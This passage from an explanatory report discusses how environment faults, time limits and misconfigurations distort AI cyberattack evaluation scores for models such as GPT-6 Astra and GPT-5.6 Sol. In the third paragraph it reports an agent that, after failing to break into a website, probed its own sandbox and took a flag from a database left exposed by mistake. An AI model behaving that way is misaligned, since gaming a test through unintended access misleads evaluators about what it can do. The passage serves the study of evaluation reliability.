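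These times also show that time limits still matter for the best models. The median time for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes was 42.6 hours, so at least six of them took that long or longer. With a 24-hour limit, the model would have failed in at least half of its runs, and the logs would have recorded only that it ran out of time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are similarly uncertain, because the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, as AISI notes in remarks reported by Thesis9. A score of zero is particularly hard to interpret, because a single success would have shown that the model can break into the network.

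Errors in a test can raise scores as well as lower them. A misconfiguration in Zero Energy gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI says the agents effectively started with a foothold in the network. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' ability to move through a company's systems than of their ability to get in from outside. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version.

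Wiz Research and Irregular found a more direct case. After failing to break into a website, an agent explored its own sandbox and discovered a database that the evaluators had left accessible by mistake. The database contained the flag, and the agent submitted it. An evaluator who looks for faults only in failed runs would miss errors like these and end up with scores that are too high.

Missing software seems to have been a minor obstacle for the Astra models. Constantin reports that the agents had no internet access in Zero Energy but built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A poorly equipped sandbox hinders an agent less if it can make the tools it lacks. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors may therefore reflect both better attacks and better recovery from practical problems, and it could be smaller in a test that supplied every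 useful tool.

Environment failures can also have had little effect on GPT-6 Astra's scores in other tests of short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% for the model, both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 94% and 85% on the same two types of task. Since GPT-6 Astra never failed, every task could be completed in the sandbox. A missing tool could still have contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures if GPT-6 Astra found a way around it.

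On tasks that involve avoiding detection, the two models scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. They may share a weakness, but a fault in about half of the tasks would produce the same pattern. The evaluators could tell which explanation is right by checking whether both models failed the same tasks and whether a person can solve those tasks on the same machine.

Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. AISI built Zero Energy to follow many standard defensive practices, so the two organisations probably define a well-defended system differently. Zero Energy also had no security staff watching for intruders.

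OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. If OpenAI's test used the same 41 flaws and required full control, every task is solvable, and broken tasks can't explain why earlier models failed. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Faults in the new sandbox could also have caused some of the failures, since users have had less time to find them. The overall score doesn't show how many failures came from such faults.
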